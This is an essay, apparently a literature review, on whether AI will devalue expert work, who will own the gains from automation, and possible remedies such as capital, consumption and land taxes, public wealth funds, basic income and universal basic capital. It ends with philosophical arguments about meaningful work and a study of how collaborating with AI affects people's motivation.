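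Steps can also lose their protection from automation because of their place in the process. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence in which AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row. AI may then take over a step in the middle even if a person does it better. Suppose an analyst is slightly better than AI at choosing which figures go into a report. If AI gathers the data before that step and writes the text after it, the effort of stopping to brief the analyst could outweigh the benefit of the better choice.

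Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to the whole economy. If every product needs many kinds of work and none can easily stand in for another, output depends on the scarcest kind, the "weak link". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines did some set of tasks with infinite productivity. Their answer is that output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

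where s is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks today and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other tasks can replace them. They take σ to be about 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so producing it infinitely well would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%. The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain from cognitive work would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

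Long-run wages depend on what happens to the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always stay with people, labour's share of income rises towards 100%, because everything else becomes so cheap. (Labour kept only half in the example of the accountant and the electrician because that example assumed a σ of 1.) If machines eventually do every task, labour's share falls to zero. In an intermediate case, people's share of the tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, and the split of income stays close to today's.

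This is a strong argument that some human work will be valuable, but a much weaker one that knowledge work will be. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may do for decades include sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Only one of their five examples, negotiating a delicate business deal, is clearly office work. If AI did all cognitive tasks with infinite productivity, those tasks' share of income would fall to nothing, and the rewards would go to carers and electricians.

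Knowledge workers therefore need weak links of their own. Jones (2026) suggests one in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, pointing out that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Hong's test of AI on Epoch AI's own work suggests that such links remained in late 2026, but it doesn't show that they will last.

Those who expect full automation mostly accept the weak-links argument but think automation will come sooner. For that reason, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers. For workers, how automation unfolds matters as much as how fast it happens. *Automation, Partial and Full* derives a reversal like the consultant's: the human share of output rises while machines do some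 steps of a complex task, and falls once they can do them all. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) adds that wages can collapse when too few tasks remain for people, even if machines can never do those tasks. A shrinking group of superstars could then earn ever more while most workers lost nearly all their pay.

### Slow adoption, liability and trust

Even if an AI can do a job, it may be decades before employers use it for that job. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes the economy only as fast as organisations and institutions can adapt to it.

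At the American telephone company AT&T, for example, operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half of the workforce. Inventors had built mechanical switches by the 1880s, but AT&T began to install them in earnest only in the late 1910s, and needed most of a century to automate the work completely. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) attribute the delay to how closely the operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Lawyers' work is similarly tied to the rest of a law firm, because the firm's fees depend on billable hours, its future partners learn by drafting documents, and its insurers expect a lawyer to have read what goes out.

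Liability slows this change further. A client can sue a negligent accountant, and a regulator can take away a doctor's licence, so the person who answers for the work will want to check it. The malformed bathroom model described earlier shows why checking is still necessary.

Legal requirements for human approval may not protect all experts' jobs. Even if a qualified person must sign every audit, one auditor with good AI might do the work of ten. Legal protection can also make it harder for newcomers to find work. Klein Teeselink and Carey found that job postings fell further in countries with strict employment laws, probably because firms hesitated to hire people they might later be unable to dismiss.

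Pay also may not hold up in the end, even if automation is delayed. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the displaced telephone operators found other work, but at lower pay. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks that people do declines only slowly in the long run, even if full automation is the eventual outcome, yet long-run wages stagnate while the economy grows explosively.

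The argument from slow adoption would fail if AI could fit into existing organisations without rebuilding them, or if new firms with nothing to rebuild used it instead. AT&T had to replace physical equipment across a continent, but an AI agent can use the same email and spreadsheets as the employee it replaces. Imas describes firms abroad that run "dark warehouses" around the clock with very few people, in buildings designed for machines from the start. An accountancy firm could also be designed that way. Liability would stop being an obstacle once insurers had enough records to price an AI's mistakes and found them cheaper than a professional's. As of late 2026, AI fails more than half of freelance projects and some of its errors are hard to spot, which suggests that most professional work has not reached that point.

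### Paying for a person

Some customers may keep paying for people even when machines do the work equally well. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a human took part. He thinks the usual example, a ballerina, makes the sector look too small. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, calls pharmacies, reads results and talks to patients. If AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and patients would pay extra for a human to do those two things, the doctor would have a relational job.

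Imas and colleagues tested the idea with an art print that people could buy with their own money. One group saw a print by a human artist and another saw one by AI, and both learned that only one copy existed. People valued the human's print much more highly. When they heard there were 500 copies, the price of the human's print fell a lot, while the price of the AI's did not change. Imas interprets the premium as payment for a connection with the artist that disappears when the print becomes a commodity.

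If that is right, it offers limited comfort to most knowledge workers, because a standard lease or a set of company accounts is much closer to the 500 copies than to the unique print. Therapy, teaching and some legal advice are closer to the unique print, but even there, the argument about expertise suggests that pay might fall although the job survives. A doctor whose remaining task is to explain and comfort does not need a decade of medical training, so more people could qualify for the work.

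Patel put the main economic objection to Imas and the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI in the same interview. People will spend some of their money on each other and some on what machines make, but the machine economy has no reason to buy a coffee from a human barista, so money would flow out of the human economy. Trammell added that a Mongolian economist long ago might have predicted that, once horses and yurts became plentiful, people would spend almost everything on singers. Instead, inventors kept coming up with new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

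Imas accepts that the argument fails if machines supply new kinds of goods fast enough, or if people's preference for humans is too weak or applies to too few jobs. The history of computing offers some evidence for each side. The number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, so a good can become so abundant that people spend a shrinking share of their income on it. But Patel notes that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, because smarter models have found better uses for it. Nobody yet has the data to settle the question. Imas proposes asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human at each step, and says economists have not measured this.

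### Occupations that do not exist yet

The longest-running evidence in favour of expert work is the history of new jobs replacing old ones. Six in ten Americans have job titles that nobody used in 1940. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990, social media managers before 2005 or data scientists before 2018. Around 1820 Ricardo predicted that machines would take over the jobs of the time. Imas points out that they did, yet the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is close to its record high.

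Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, explain why new work matters more than an equal amount of extra old work. New work requires knowledge that few people have yet, so it pays a premium. They think this helps explain why labour's share of income held up through decades of automation. New work also responds to demand. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, the factories that the United States built during the Second World War seem to have moved local workers into better-paid, more expert jobs.

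Counting new occupations overstates the change somewhat. The agencies first recognised sommeliers in 2010, though people had long been choosing wine for restaurant guests. A more serious problem is that the new jobs usually go to different people. Autor and Thompson observe that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. By their account, working-class living standards didn't begin to rise until about fifty years into the Industrial Revolution, and a delay that long would outlast the career of a translator who is now forty-five.

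Those who expect full automation reply that past automation has only been partial. Trammell told Patel that, in a sense, no product has ever been fully automated. Even for computers and electronics, about half of the value still goes to labour once the whole supply chain is counted. Earlier machines could not learn the new occupations they created, but AI learns from examples, so a system that creates a job might soon be able to do it.

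People should still have a head start on new tasks, which have no archive of past examples and no automatic way of scoring results, the two things AI learns from best. The value of new expertise will depend on how long that head start lasts compared with the time people need to train. Data science has paid well for more than a decade, long enough for universities to set up degrees and for graduates to profit from them. If AI mastered the next such field within two years, the wage premium would be gone before most students finished their degrees.

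## The view that the problem is who owns the wealth, not the loss of work

Most people live on their wages, which is why it matters so much whether expert work keeps its value. A third group of writers would rather change people's reliance on wages. They argue that if machines make society richer, having less work to do is good news, and hardship comes only from a few people owning the machines. In the example of the accountant and the electrician, the two end up earning $25 and $100 an hour in an economy that produces $24,875. If they owned the compute in equal shares, each would receive more than $12,000 an hour, and it would hardly matter that their skills had become cheap.

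Economists who take this view treat AI as a problem of distribution. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that economists who say progress can make everybody better off should also explain how to bring that about. In their thought experiment, people can buy insurance before they know whether they will be inventors or workers. Workers would insure against losing their jobs to a machine, and the inventors who profited from the machine would pay out. Nobody can buy this insurance, because people would have had to sign the contract before anyone could describe AI, and by now the premium would be enormous. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that taxing the winners to compensate the losers substitutes for the missing insurance and so brings the economy closer to an ideal market.

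They accept that this works only if taxes and transfers don't waste too much. Otherwise, the winners can't make up the losers' losses, and workers have good reason to oppose the technology. The same is true of so-so automation, which creates hardly any new wealth to share. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel suggested that AI might put many people out of work without creating enough wealth to pay them. Trammell thought this could happen only in a narrow range of cases, because AI good enough to replace whole professions would probably also make the economy grow very fast.

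Other writers welcome the end of jobs for its own sake. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people because it gives employers power over them, takes up much of their lives and leaves many of them insecure. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Aaron Bastani looks forward to machines and solar power making most goods abundant, and prefers free public services, such as housing and transport, to a cash income. Someone still has to pay for a life without wages, so these writers' arguments also depend on who owns the wealth.

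By 2026 that question had reached a wide audience. MIT's *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?* (2026) announces a New York Times round table of the same name, in which Autor, Korinek and Natasha Sarin discussed what AI will do to the job market. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect that, without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines take over the work, or to their heirs.

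### When the gains reach wages

Owners don't always get the gains from new machines. Who gets them depends on how easily machines can replace people and how quickly investors can add more machines. Suppose each worker uses $400,000 of machines and produces $100,000 a year. Savers will pay for machines only if the machines earn 10% a year, enough to cover wear and reward the savers for waiting. The owners therefore receive $40,000, and the worker gets the other $60,000.

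Now AI raises output to $150,000 per worker, but every set of machines still needs a person. At first the owners may keep the extra $50,000. But if machines earn more than 10%, savers will fund more of them, and the firms that use them will compete for a fixed number of workers. Wages rise until machines earn 10% again, and workers then have the whole gain. If investors can't add machines quickly, for example because chips are scarce, owners can keep much of the gain in the meantime.

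The result is very different if a robot that costs $100,000 can do everything the worker does. A set of machines with its own robot costs $500,000 and makes $150,000 a year, a 30% return. Hiring a person instead spares the owner the $100,000 price of a robot, which is worth $30,000 a year at that return, so the wage drops to $30,000. Further saving does not raise the wage again, because each new set of machines can come with a robot.

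| Stage (per worker, per year) | Machines | Output | Wage | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 60% |
| AI helps, people still needed | $400,000 | $150,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | 73% |
| Robots can replace people | $400,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | 20% |
| The same, after years of saving | $5 million | $1.53 million | $30,000 | $1.5 million | 2% |

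These numbers are illustrative. Despite Restrepo's guarantee, the wage can fall below its old level here because people also need ordinary machines to work with, and the owners now have a better use for those machines.

Trammell and Patel make the same distinction in their reading of the French economist Thomas Piketty. In 2013 Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more equipment, each piece earned less and the workers who used it earned more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They argue that he will be right about the future, once machines can work without people.

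The economist Brian Albrecht is not convinced that the economy will reach the last row of the table. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that this can happen only if machines keep earning more than savers require, however many there already are. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, machines have to earn at least 33%. Those in the last row earn 30%, so nobody would build them at that rate of depreciation.

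This objection is about whether owners will end up with everything. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will increase owners' share of income, and considers cases in which that share settles at 60%, 70% or 80%. Even those shares would mean a large loss for people who live on wages, so the argument about ownership doesn't depend on the most extreme forecast.

### Competition between AI companies

An AI company earns an ordinary return on its computers, and it can also charge a premium if few rivals have a model as good. Korinek and Stiglitz explain that when many firms could make the same invention, competition drives the expected premium down to zero and customers benefit from lower prices. The premium can last when it is hard for new firms to enter the market.

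Imas compares the two outcomes to electricity and social media. Most of the benefit of electricity goes to the people and businesses that use it, while social media platforms kept much of the money. Open models help make AI more like electricity because they have stayed close behind the frontier. If they continue to do so, every company will have access to strong AI, and someone who owns a little of every company will share in the gain.

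Trammell sees a drawback in this, because a company can slow down for safety without losing its lead only if its rivals are well behind. He suggests that a company could keep such a lead while many people own its shares.

Competition among AI companies also helps workers less than it seems to. Lower prices most help people with money to spend, as Korinek and Stiglitz note, and someone who has lost a salary has little. Competition doesn't remove the ordinary return on machines either. The robots in the table earn 30% without any monopoly, so even if AI companies were perfectly competitive, it would still matter who owns the data centres and robots.

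### Who owns the machines now

Shares in companies are a rough guide to who would gain, and in the United States a small group holds most of them. Trammell and Patel give these figures for 2023:

| Households by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to profiting from automation, since ordinary houses play no part in making chips, robots or energy.

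Applying these proportions to the earlier example shows why the economists worry. Suppose people owned the machines the way American households owned shares in 2023. Before AI, the poorer half have an average income of $60,800, including $800 from shares, and the richest 1% average about $2.2 million. When robots can replace people, the average for the poorer half falls to $32,400 even though the economy produces 50% more, while the average for the richest 1% rises to $6.5 million. In the last row, where output has grown fifteenfold, the richest 1% average about $81 million and the poorer half are back at $60,000.

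The real split could be better or worse than this. Wealth as a whole is less concentrated than share ownership. But private companies, which ordinary savers can rarely invest in, held 19% of US corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell told Patel he expects it to become easier to own a slice of the whole market, partly because the leading AI companies seemed likely to go public. Anthropic filed to do so in October 2026, though Fortune reported that outside shareholders will have almost no control over the company.

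Trammell and Patel also expect wealth gaps to widen. Rich people save more of their income and can get into better investments, and heirs who never need to work can leave a fortune to grow. In the past, people without wealth could catch up by earning wages, but that route would disappear.

### Taxing capital, spending and land

Governments now raise much of their money from taxes on wages. In the example, a 30% tax on wages brings in 18% of the economy's output before AI and 0.6% in the last row.

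Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes. Albrecht objects that workers may end up paying it. Suppose people are still needed, as in the table's second row, and the government takes 20% of what machines earn. Savers still want 10% after tax, so firms have to pay them 12.5% before tax, or $50,000 per worker instead of $40,000. The extra $10,000 comes out of wages. The government can give it back to workers, but if firms also use fewer machines, workers lose more than the tax raises.

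The example suggests that the tax would work in a fully automated economy, although Albrecht argues that it would fail there too because people could simply stop saving. In the last row, machines earn 30% before the tax and 24% after it, far more than the 10% that savers want. The wage stays at $30,000 because the cost of a robot determines it, and the tax raises $300,000 per worker. The tax slows growth because owners have less to reinvest, and saving would stop if the tax took more than two-thirds of what machines earn. A capital tax is therefore likely to do workers more harm during the transition than after it.

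The harder problem is that owners can move their money abroad. If capital earns 5% a year and an investor puts all the proceeds into a country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax country after about a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes a year. Trammell and Patel think only a worldwide agreement would work, and they are not optimistic about getting one. Today large countries can put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is small, but a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

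Some critics reject the case for higher taxes on capital altogether. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* argues that capital and labour both face top federal rates of about 40% in the United States, and that tools such as the spreadsheet made accountants more valuable. Trammell and Patel cite studies finding that dividends and capital gains face lower effective rates than wages in most rich countries. The spreadsheet example illustrates the case in the table's second row, where people are still needed, and neither side can assume that this will remain true.

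Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, would start by taxing consumption instead. A consumption tax with a constant rate gives people no reason to spend now rather than later, so it doesn't discourage saving. It also taxes existing wealth when its owners spend it. If the government paid out the proceeds equally, the system would be progressive, because people who spend a lot would pay more than they got back.

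The same reasoning applies to popular proposals for AI taxes. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, works as a consumption tax when it applies to a person chatting with an AI at home, but it discourages production when it applies to a firm that uses AI to make something else. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use. They would reserve taxes on compute and robots mainly for a later stage, when AI systems act on their own behalf and use most resources for purposes other than human consumption.

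At that stage the government would have to take part of the AI systems' capital directly, weighing how much to take now against how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best share to take each year equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If capital grows by 20% a year and people are less willing to put off consumption, the best share rises to about 11%.

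A consumption tax, however, does not change who owns the wealth, and people who spend little of their fortune pay little tax. This matters to Trammell and Patel because they want to spread power as well as income. They especially favour taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving.

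Taxing land and other natural resources would avoid most of these difficulties, since nobody can make less land or move it abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz think such taxes could eventually raise all the money needed. If machines can copy human labour without limit, the gains eventually go to the owners of whatever people can't make more of, and the government can tax those gains without harming the economy. Trammell and Patel agree about the long run, but note that natural resources now earn only about 5% of income worldwide, a share that might stay low for a long time. That is too little to replace most people's wages.

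### Public funds

A government can also own part of the machines itself. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public wealth funds as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund pays little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces labour, the fund pays a lot just when taxes on wages raise too little. Nobody has to predict which will happen, which is useful because Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe the nature, timing and size of AI's effects on the US economy as highly uncertain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

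In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for a fund that would own half of each of the largest American AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends to the public and help to fund housing and other public needs. Companies would hand over the equity once, and a seven-member commission would manage it, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), which describes a Congressional Research Service study. The government would also get voting rights and seats on company boards.

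The payments would be small at first. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives an estimate of $7 trillion for the fund and an initial dividend of 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for everyone in the United States. If the fund paid only the country's 270 million or so adults, each would get about $1,300. To pay each adult the $30,000 that workers lose in the table when robots arrive, at the same 5%, the fund would need to be worth about $162 trillion, 23 times as much.

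But if robots did arrive, the fund would grow beyond $7 trillion. In the table, owners' income rises from $40,000 per worker before AI to $1.5 million in the last row. If the fund's payments grew at the same pace, they would rise from $1,300 to almost $49,000 a year. This depends on the fund owning the right companies. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over the market.

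Taking the shares by law also raises legal and economic problems. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Korinek and Lockwood explain that, in theory, an unexpected one-off tax on existing capital would do no harm, because people can't undo investments they have already made. In practice, they say, investors would suspect that the government would do it again, and would invest less. Trammell would therefore prefer the government to raise money with a broad tax and buy the shares at the market price, rather than seize part of a few well-known companies.

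The bill's defenders reply that the public has already contributed to AI's development. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that the models would be worthless without the data people produced, and that public board members could block decisions that harm Americans. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly note that taxpayers funded much of the research that led to AI. But a government that earned its income from AI companies might be slower to regulate them.

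President Trump has also discussed government stakes in AI companies with industry representatives, though the Congressional Research Service found that nobody had published details by July 2026. Companies can promise to share exceptional profits through what economists call a windfall clause. Such a clause needs no new law, but it covers only the companies that sign up.

### Basic income or shares for everyone

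Once a government has the money, it can give people cash or property. Korinek and Juelfs, in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, conclude that some form of basic income will be necessary to avoid mass misery if wages fall a lot. They say this income could come from widely owned capital or from a state benefit, and they would not make it depend on having a job. People who enjoy work could keep doing it for its own sake.

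Cash would help people sooner than shares. Imas notes that a negative income tax, which guarantees everyone a minimum and taxes what they earn on top, would protect people as soon as it became law, while shares take years to produce a useful return. But cash payments are expensive. Paying 270 million adults $20,000 a year would take $5.4 trillion, about a sixth of what the US economy produces. Trials of cash payments can show how recipients live, but not whether a government could afford to pay everybody.

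Giving the money only to people who lost their jobs to AI would be much cheaper but hard to do fairly. Patel gives the example of a Meta employee who earns $200,000 a year and is among the first to be laid off. The government would have to establish that AI was the cause, then persuade people who still work and earn far less to pay for a replacement salary.

Imas's main worry about basic income is political. People who can work can sell their labour, but people who live on a basic income depend on whoever is in power. Imas sees an advantage in universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares in companies to keep. The New Republic published a similar argument for making displaced workers owners of the machines that replaced them. Somebody would have to decide which companies to include, however, and people with urgent bills may sell their shares early, which would return ownership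 to the rich. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend such capital.

The two designs can work together. In the early years, a fund or a set of shares would pay too little to live on, so cash payments would have to cover sudden losses of income. Governments could buy shares during those years, before they know whether they will need them.

### What people can demand when nobody needs their work

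These remedies all assume that people without wealth will have enough power to get it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay first published on Substack, argues that AI that replaces labour weakens the reasons societies have to care about people, and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. States have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and firms have needed them as staff. A strike by accountants would not hurt a firm if machines did the accounts, and a ruler with an army of obedient robots would not need popular support.

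The objection has some historical support. Trammell and Patel describe the theory that democracy spread because factories gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If AI takes that power away, votes might come to matter less too.

Their first reply is that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now hesitate to tax high incomes heavily because they want people to work hard and start companies, and that reason disappears when machines do both. Many people also find inherited wealth harder to justify than high pay. This is a good argument about what voters would want, but the objection is that voters may no longer be able to get it.

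Their other reply is that people whose work nobody needs can still have power because of the damage they could do. AI might give many more people access to weapons such as engineered viruses, and a government would have to take their demands seriously. One reader commented that such weapons threaten other people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government might respond by controlling its population more tightly. This objection seems stronger than the reply. A society that shares its wealth out of mutual fear would also be a bad one to live in.

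A better answer is to settle who owns the wealth while people still have bargaining power. Employers still need most of their staff, and governments still depend on taxing their pay. Citizens who already held shares would be harder to cut off than those who received a benefit, because a government that cancelled one group's shares would alarm every other owner. Patel doubts that any government-run scheme can avoid depending on the government, and property is only as safe as the courts that protect it.

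People in countries that don't make AI have even less to bargain with. An American fund would pay Americans, and nobody in Nigeria can vote for a share of it. Poor countries have grown quickly since the middle of the 20th century largely by putting their workers to more productive use, a way to grow that stops working when machines replace labour. Imas and Trammell suggest that such countries should invest in the companies that stand to gain from AI, and Trammell thinks they should start now. If returns are high, even modest savings could buy a lot later on, though the countries most at risk have the least money to invest.

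A company can also offer the public shares that give them part of its profits but almost no control over its decisions, as Anthropic's filing shows. Such shares would replace some of the income that people lose with their jobs, but little of the bargaining power.

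## The view that losing fulfilling work is a harm in itself

Suppose the remedies for concentrated ownership worked, and a public fund paid a former accountant more each year than the job had. A fourth group of writers thinks the accountant might still have lost something money can't replace. Besides a salary, the job provided colleagues, clients who depended on the work, and a skill to keep improving.

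Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, separates two problems for a society with too little work. The economic problem is how to give people an income, and the meaning problem is how they will find purpose once work is no longer at the centre of their lives. Taxes, funds and shares address only the economic problem. Economists have mostly ignored the meaning problem because their textbook models treat work as something unpleasant that people do for the wage. In public, though, several take the opposite position. Acemoglu, for instance, has argued that good jobs give people purpose and that redistribution does not.

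The Catholic Church has taught something similar for decades. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II wrote that people achieve fulfilment as human beings through work. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

### What a job gives besides pay

In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)*, the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016) list four things that people get from work besides money: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. An accountant attains excellence by getting better at untangling messy books, and contributes to society by keeping a small business out of trouble with the tax office. Colleagues provide community, and clients who trust the accountant's judgment provide recognition.

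Gheaus and Herzog argue that most people have to work for a living, and that work leaves them little chance to find these goods elsewhere. They don't say that the goods exist only in jobs. Their argument is a good reason to care about how a society shares out its interesting jobs today, but a weaker reason to think that redistribution wouldn't fully make up for losing fulfilling work. An unconditional income would give people time to find these goods outside their jobs.

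Another argument is that people need organisations in order to contribute much to society, however much free time they have. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) takes this argument from the philosophers Kim and Scheller-Wolf. Employers bring together equipment, colleagues and customers. A structural engineer with a free year can read about bridges but can't build one alone. Charities and clubs can organise people too, but to replace employers they would have to absorb millions of former employees.

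### Finding the same goods elsewhere

The philosopher John Danaher, who welcomes the end of jobs, replies that people don't need a paid job to find the four goods. They already find them in volunteering and hobbies, and would do so more often if jobs didn't take up their time.

This reply works better for some of the goods than for others. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet people still study the game and take pride in improving, so people can still pursue excellence at something a machine does better. A choir or a sports club can provide community. Contribution is harder to replace. If AI gives excellent legal advice for almost nothing, a volunteer at a free legal clinic contributes little more than a lawyer who charges for advice. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm call this an "achievement gap", meaning that a person no longer plays a crucial part in producing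 the result. An AI that is good enough to take over a profession could create the same gap in much unpaid work. The safest contributions are probably those in which the particular person matters, such as looking after a friend.

Many jobs also offer little of the four goods. Susskind collects surveys, all from 2021 or earlier. When researchers asked adults in 17 advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, a quarter mentioned their occupation or career. In US surveys, almost 70% of workers were not engaged in their work or were actively disengaged from it, and only half said they got a sense of identity from their job. In Britain, almost 40% of people thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. Many of these people might be glad to lose their jobs if they could keep the income.

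Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, warns against relying on such answers. People who compare their job with unemployment may call a bad job meaningful, while a corporate lawyer with high expectations may call a good one pointless. Spencer prefers to judge jobs by their pay, autonomy and creative content. We also learn little from the averages about architects or research scientists, who have more to lose than most workers.

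Susskind's more basic doubt is that people may care so much about work only because they grew up in a society built around it. Plato wanted to deny citizenship to people who worked with their hands, and the city of Thebes barred from office anyone who had been in trade within the past ten years. Today people spend their youth preparing for work and their old age retired from it. If most adults had no job, they might find meaning in whatever filled their days instead. So studies of unhappiness among unemployed people today may not predict how people would feel if hardly anyone worked.

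### Why the transition could still hurt

Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning depends on time and place, but argues that this makes the coming decades more worrying. People who lose their occupations soon will do so while their neighbours still go to work and society still treats a job as the mark of a respectable adult, so many will see themselves as failures or freeloaders.

Scripter also argues that people who lose their jobs may not be able to turn to other sources of meaning, even ones that may be better, because of their particular histories. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "ground project" for an undertaking so central to someone's life that it gives them a reason to go on living. Such projects grow over years, and nobody can take up a new one simply by deciding to. A graphic designer who loses the job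 to AI might agree that playing music is worthwhile but have neither the training nor the interest to do it.

Scripter distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in one person's life, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. Architects whose practice goes bankrupt suffer a whack, but they can keep designing buildings elsewhere. The disappearance of a trade over two generations is a wipe, though most of its members retire first. AI could cause both at once if it took over most architects' work within a few years.

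This argument applies even without mass unemployment. If AI created as many jobs as it destroyed, the new ones might still go mostly to other people, as they did in earlier waves of automation. Displaced workers who could get one might be unable to imagine themselves doing it.

But people can lose something and still be better off overall. Scripter cites the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who thinks that a future without work could be much better than the present, and that people might still reasonably grieve for the work that made them who they were. The harm should also fade as new generations grow up without building their lives around a career. The argument is therefore a good reason to slow the change, which Scripter favours, and to help people through it, but not to preserve jobs for ever.

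Retirement may be the closest existing comparison. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, points to studies of retirees who lost their work but had no money problems, and wants employers and AI companies to start planning for such losses now. The harm to a displaced thirty-year-old may be greater, because retirees stop working at an age when people expect them to and can look back on a career.

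Some liberals would object that a government shouldn't decide whether work makes a life meaningful. The liberal philosopher John Rawls thought people wanted meaningful work, but he left it off the list of basic goods that a just society distributes because he thought the state should not favour one idea of the good life over another. Susskind replies that this neutrality assumes a labour market varied enough for people to choose work they value. If AI removes that choice, leaving the matter to the market is no longer neutral, because people who value a career can't have one.

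### Less work and better work

Spencer thinks both sides of this debate have too simple a picture of work. Economists such as Acemoglu and his co-author Simon Johnson want to protect good jobs from automation, and they reject a basic income because it gives people money but no work. Spencer objects that they hardly consider whether people might want to work fewer hours. Post-work writers, on the other side, want machines to take over as much work as possible. He thinks they underestimate how many people like their jobs and overlook the chance to use technology to make bad jobs better.

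Spencer, drawing on Karl Marx and the designer William Morris, proposes using technology to both shorten and improve work. Suppose ten consultants each work 40 hours a week on ten-hour reports, AI takes over four hours of each report, and clients order as many reports as before. The firm can keep six consultants full time or all ten for 24 hours a week. The shorter week lets everyone keep the goods of work and gain two free days. But to earn the same weekly pay, they need an hourly wage two-thirds higher, which leaves none of the savings for clients or owners.

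A competitive market won't normally produce that result by itself. Spencer therefore wants workers to have much more control over technology, including through ownership of firms, though he admits that such radical change is unlikely. The proposal would also work only if AI left some worthwhile work for people to share.

### What AI does to people who keep their jobs

When clerks took over the chores in Drucker's hospital, the nurses kept the part of the job they cared about. Susskind doubts that AI will have the same effect. It can already do tasks that people tend to find meaningful, such as diagnosing patients and designing buildings, and the tasks it leaves may be no more interesting than the ones it takes. Employers can also use it to monitor staff and set tighter targets.

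In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report four online experiments in which 3,562 people did short writing and brainstorming tasks of the kind common in offices. Some used AI for the first task and then did a different one alone, while others worked alone throughout. AI improved people's work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When people went from working with AI to working alone, their interest in the task fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%, according to the researchers' summary in *Harvard Business Review*.

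The drop came after people stopped using AI, which suggests that AI makes ordinary work feel duller by comparison. That matters in jobs that mix work done with AI and work done without it. The experiments don't show that working with AI is itself dull. The tasks took minutes and the participants had no career at stake, so the effect might fade or grow in a real job.

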